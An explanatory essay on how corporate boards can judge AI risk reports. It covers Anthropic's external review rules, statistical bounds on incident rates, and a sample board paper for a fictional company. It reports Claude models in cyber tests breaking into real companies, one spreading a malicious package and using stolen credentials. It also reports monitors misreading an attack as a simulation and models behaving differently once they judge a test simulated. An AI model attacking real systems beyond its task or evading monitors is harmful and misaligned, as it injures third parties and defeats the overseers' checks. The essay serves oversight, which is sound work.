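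Anthropic's policy entitled its directors to see the underlying report, so they could have read that the speed-up might be more than twofold. Investors and the public had only the more reassuring sentence for almost three months.

### Who may review a risk report, and what they may publish

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a model beyond the threshold and the public version is significantly redacted. Redactions are significant if they prevent an outside reader from judging whether the company's conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description. If Anthropic had concluded in August that its models were beyond the threshold, any one of the four could have triggered this review.

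Anthropic sets three conditions for reviewers. They need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. They need reasons to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on AI developers for its revenue and reputation should not do the work. They must also have no conflict of interest. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic, and the reviewers and managers cannot be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval.

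Anthropic may redact its public report to comply with the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or keep dangerous information from attackers. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. A full reviewer sees almost everything, since Anthropic can withhold material only to obey legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights. The reviewer judges whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether any conceal the basis of a disagreement. The reviewer may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

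The October review did not meet this standard, because Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic deserves credit for not using the veto, but if it had blocked publication, readers could not have known about the review.

Timing is a weakness even in a full review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board's review, and may later require this. Until that happens, the outside review is more of a check on the next decision than on the one in the report.

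In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges doubts that METR can do this job at all. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts laboratory staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Anthropic's rule would apply to a marriage but not to a close friendship.

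METR's findings in November count against the suspicion that METR tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. They don't resolve another of SE Gyges's objections, which is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

Directors will often read that a model completed thousands of tests without an incident. This rules out a high incident rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If each run independently has a chance *p* of an incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on *p*. After 1,000 runs without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

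Anthropic began searching its own tests for incidents on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three break-ins. In all three, the models had been told in their prompts that they were offline, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

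In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying the target as real. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything, so a board could have inferred very little from a lack of complaints.

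Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000. The 95% upper bound is 5.5 per 100,000. At that rate, Anthropic would expect 7.75 incidents in the same number of runs, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 5%.

At a million runs a day, the observed rate would produce about 21 incidents daily, and the upper bound about 55. These figures don't predict what would happen with paying customers, because the models were trying to hack something with their cyber safeguards off, but they show that a small percentage can still mean many incidents at that scale. A company that wanted 95% confidence in fewer than one incident a day would need three million runs without an incident. For fewer than one a year, it would need about 1.1 billion.

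The rate also depends on what the company counts:

| Search or test | Count | Out of | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July search, by incident | 3 | 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
| July search, by run | 6 | 141,006 runs | 4.3 |
| Wider search later that summer, by incident | 4 | About 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, by run | 9 | 43 runs | 20,930 |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, which is why the first two rows differ. The wider search included huge numbers of transcripts in which nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that in the British test, the government's testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. They counted any action beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organisations.

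An executive could truthfully report any of these figures to a board. The lowest would be the most misleading, because the model had little opportunity to do this kind of harm in most of the 481 million transcripts. A director should ask how many of the runs included a real chance to fail.

### Why the real rate may be higher than the bound

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeating a test many times gives a company evidence mostly about that test. Anthropic's runs were not independent, because the same partner had built every test in which an incident occurred, and the same kind of mistake had left all of those tests online.

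A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats of each scenario and *ρ* measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 to 1. Suppose Larkfield runs 1,000 scenarios 100 times each and finds no incidents. With a modest *ρ* of 0.1, those 100,000 runs are equivalent to only about 9,200 independent ones.

A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access. These transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. In a letter his office released, Congressman Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered two questions that a director could also have asked: whether the three incidents were the only ones, and which models, dates and tests the 141,006 runs covered.

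Missed cases distort the estimate most when they are the worst ones. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, on the July incidents. The monitors would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, which worried the company most, because they misclassified it as a simulation based on the model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents. The wider search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged.

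Finally, a model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. It may behave better in order to pass, so good results are weak evidence of how it acts elsewhere, or it may behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

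Each of these problems would change what Larkfield could conclude from its clean 100,000 runs:

| Assumption | Upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Runs are independent, the search finds everything, and the model can't recognise a test | 3 |
| Each scenario has 100 repeats, with *ρ* at 0.1 | About 33 |
| The search finds only 60% of incidents | 5 |
| The model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of them | 30 |

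If the model recognised every test, there would be no bound. More runs of the same kind would not help, so Larkfield would need different evidence. It could keep its test machines physically separate from the internet, since a model cannot attack a company it cannot reach. Anthropic believes this kind of isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

### A one-page paper for Larkfield's board

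Suppose Larkfield has waited two weeks to repair the weakness in its model and now wants to launch on 19 March. Its directors could receive this page two days earlier:

| Item | Paper of 17 March, 10 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Claim | Until 19 June, no trick known to us will obtain usable help with a toxic chemical in more than 5% of attempts. We do not claim that nobody will find a new trick. |
| Evidence | Testers tried 30 tricks on the repaired model, 60 times each. None of the 1,800 attempts worked. We had agreed on 5 March to postpone the launch if even one did. |
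| Dissent | One tester wants another week. Our own staff devised all 30 tricks, and outsiders may think of others. The committee's chair knows the tester's name. |
| Reply | The chief executive accepts the point but recommends launching. Outside testers will start on launch day. |
| Stop conditions | We block all chemistry answers if anyone shows us a trick that works more than 5% of the time. We withdraw the model if the block fails. The engineer on duty can do either without permission. |
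| Last test of the stop | 12 March, with an outside evaluator watching. The block took 9 minutes. Withdrawal took 74 minutes, because one data centre needed a manual shutdown. |
| Decision-maker | Elin Marsh, chief executive. The safety committee can stop the launch until 6 p.m. on 18 March. |

The page follows the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, with a named person, a date, a number and a stop mechanism that somebody has tried. They also propose that the chair keep the tester's name confidential, so that a junior employee can object without being punished.

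The evidence supports the claim, because a trick that worked more than 5% of the time would have had about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. But the tester's objection is also good. The 1,800 attempts make the evidence about new tricks look stronger than it is, because they covered only 30 tricks, and each trick counts as one trial of whether a new one will work. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about one new trick in ten could still get through, even if outsiders think exactly like Larkfield's staff.

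At the earlier estimates, waiting another week would cost Larkfield $10 million in profit and the public $5 million in benefits, and an attack would do $50 billion of damage. Waiting is worthwhile for the public if a week of outside testing would reduce the chance of an attack by at least 3 in 10,000. Larkfield estimated the danger from the original weakness at 10 in 10,000, so a director who thinks outsiders might find something a third as bad should side with the tester and vote to wait.

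The page would also help directors defend against a lawsuit over their duty of oversight, so they have their own reason to want the dissent in writing.

### Whether such a paper creates false assurance

A neat page can make directors feel safer than they should, as Anthropic's far longer reports have done. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that it had left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, and it then downgraded its own February verdict. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, so any director who relied on that report was counting on protection that was partly missing.

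Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and direct training on misaligned behaviour. He complains that the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions. Its audits before release had also given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the summer's incidents.

These failures are a reason to distrust descriptions of safeguards that nobody has checked in operation. The check can be small. If 1% of Larkfield's conversations bypassed its filter, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. The sample has to cover contractors and staff as well as customers, or it would repeat Anthropic's mistake. Larkfield's page does not mention such a check, although its own safety case calls for one. A careful director would send the paper back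 for that reason alone.

It is harder to prevent a company from treating oversight as a formality. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a record can change nothing, the name on it "is decoration". Their preferred measure is the number of decisions changed after a challenge, but an executive could inflate it by adding an obvious flaw to each draft for the committee to remove. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a public review after any sufficiently serious outcome. The review would judge the decision by what people knew at the time, since executives who expect punishment for every bad result may avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down.

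Even an imperfect page is better than what Larkfield's directors received the first time. A month after launch, they read only that management had completed the safety process. This time they know that a tester wants another week, and they have until 6 p.m. the next day to agree.
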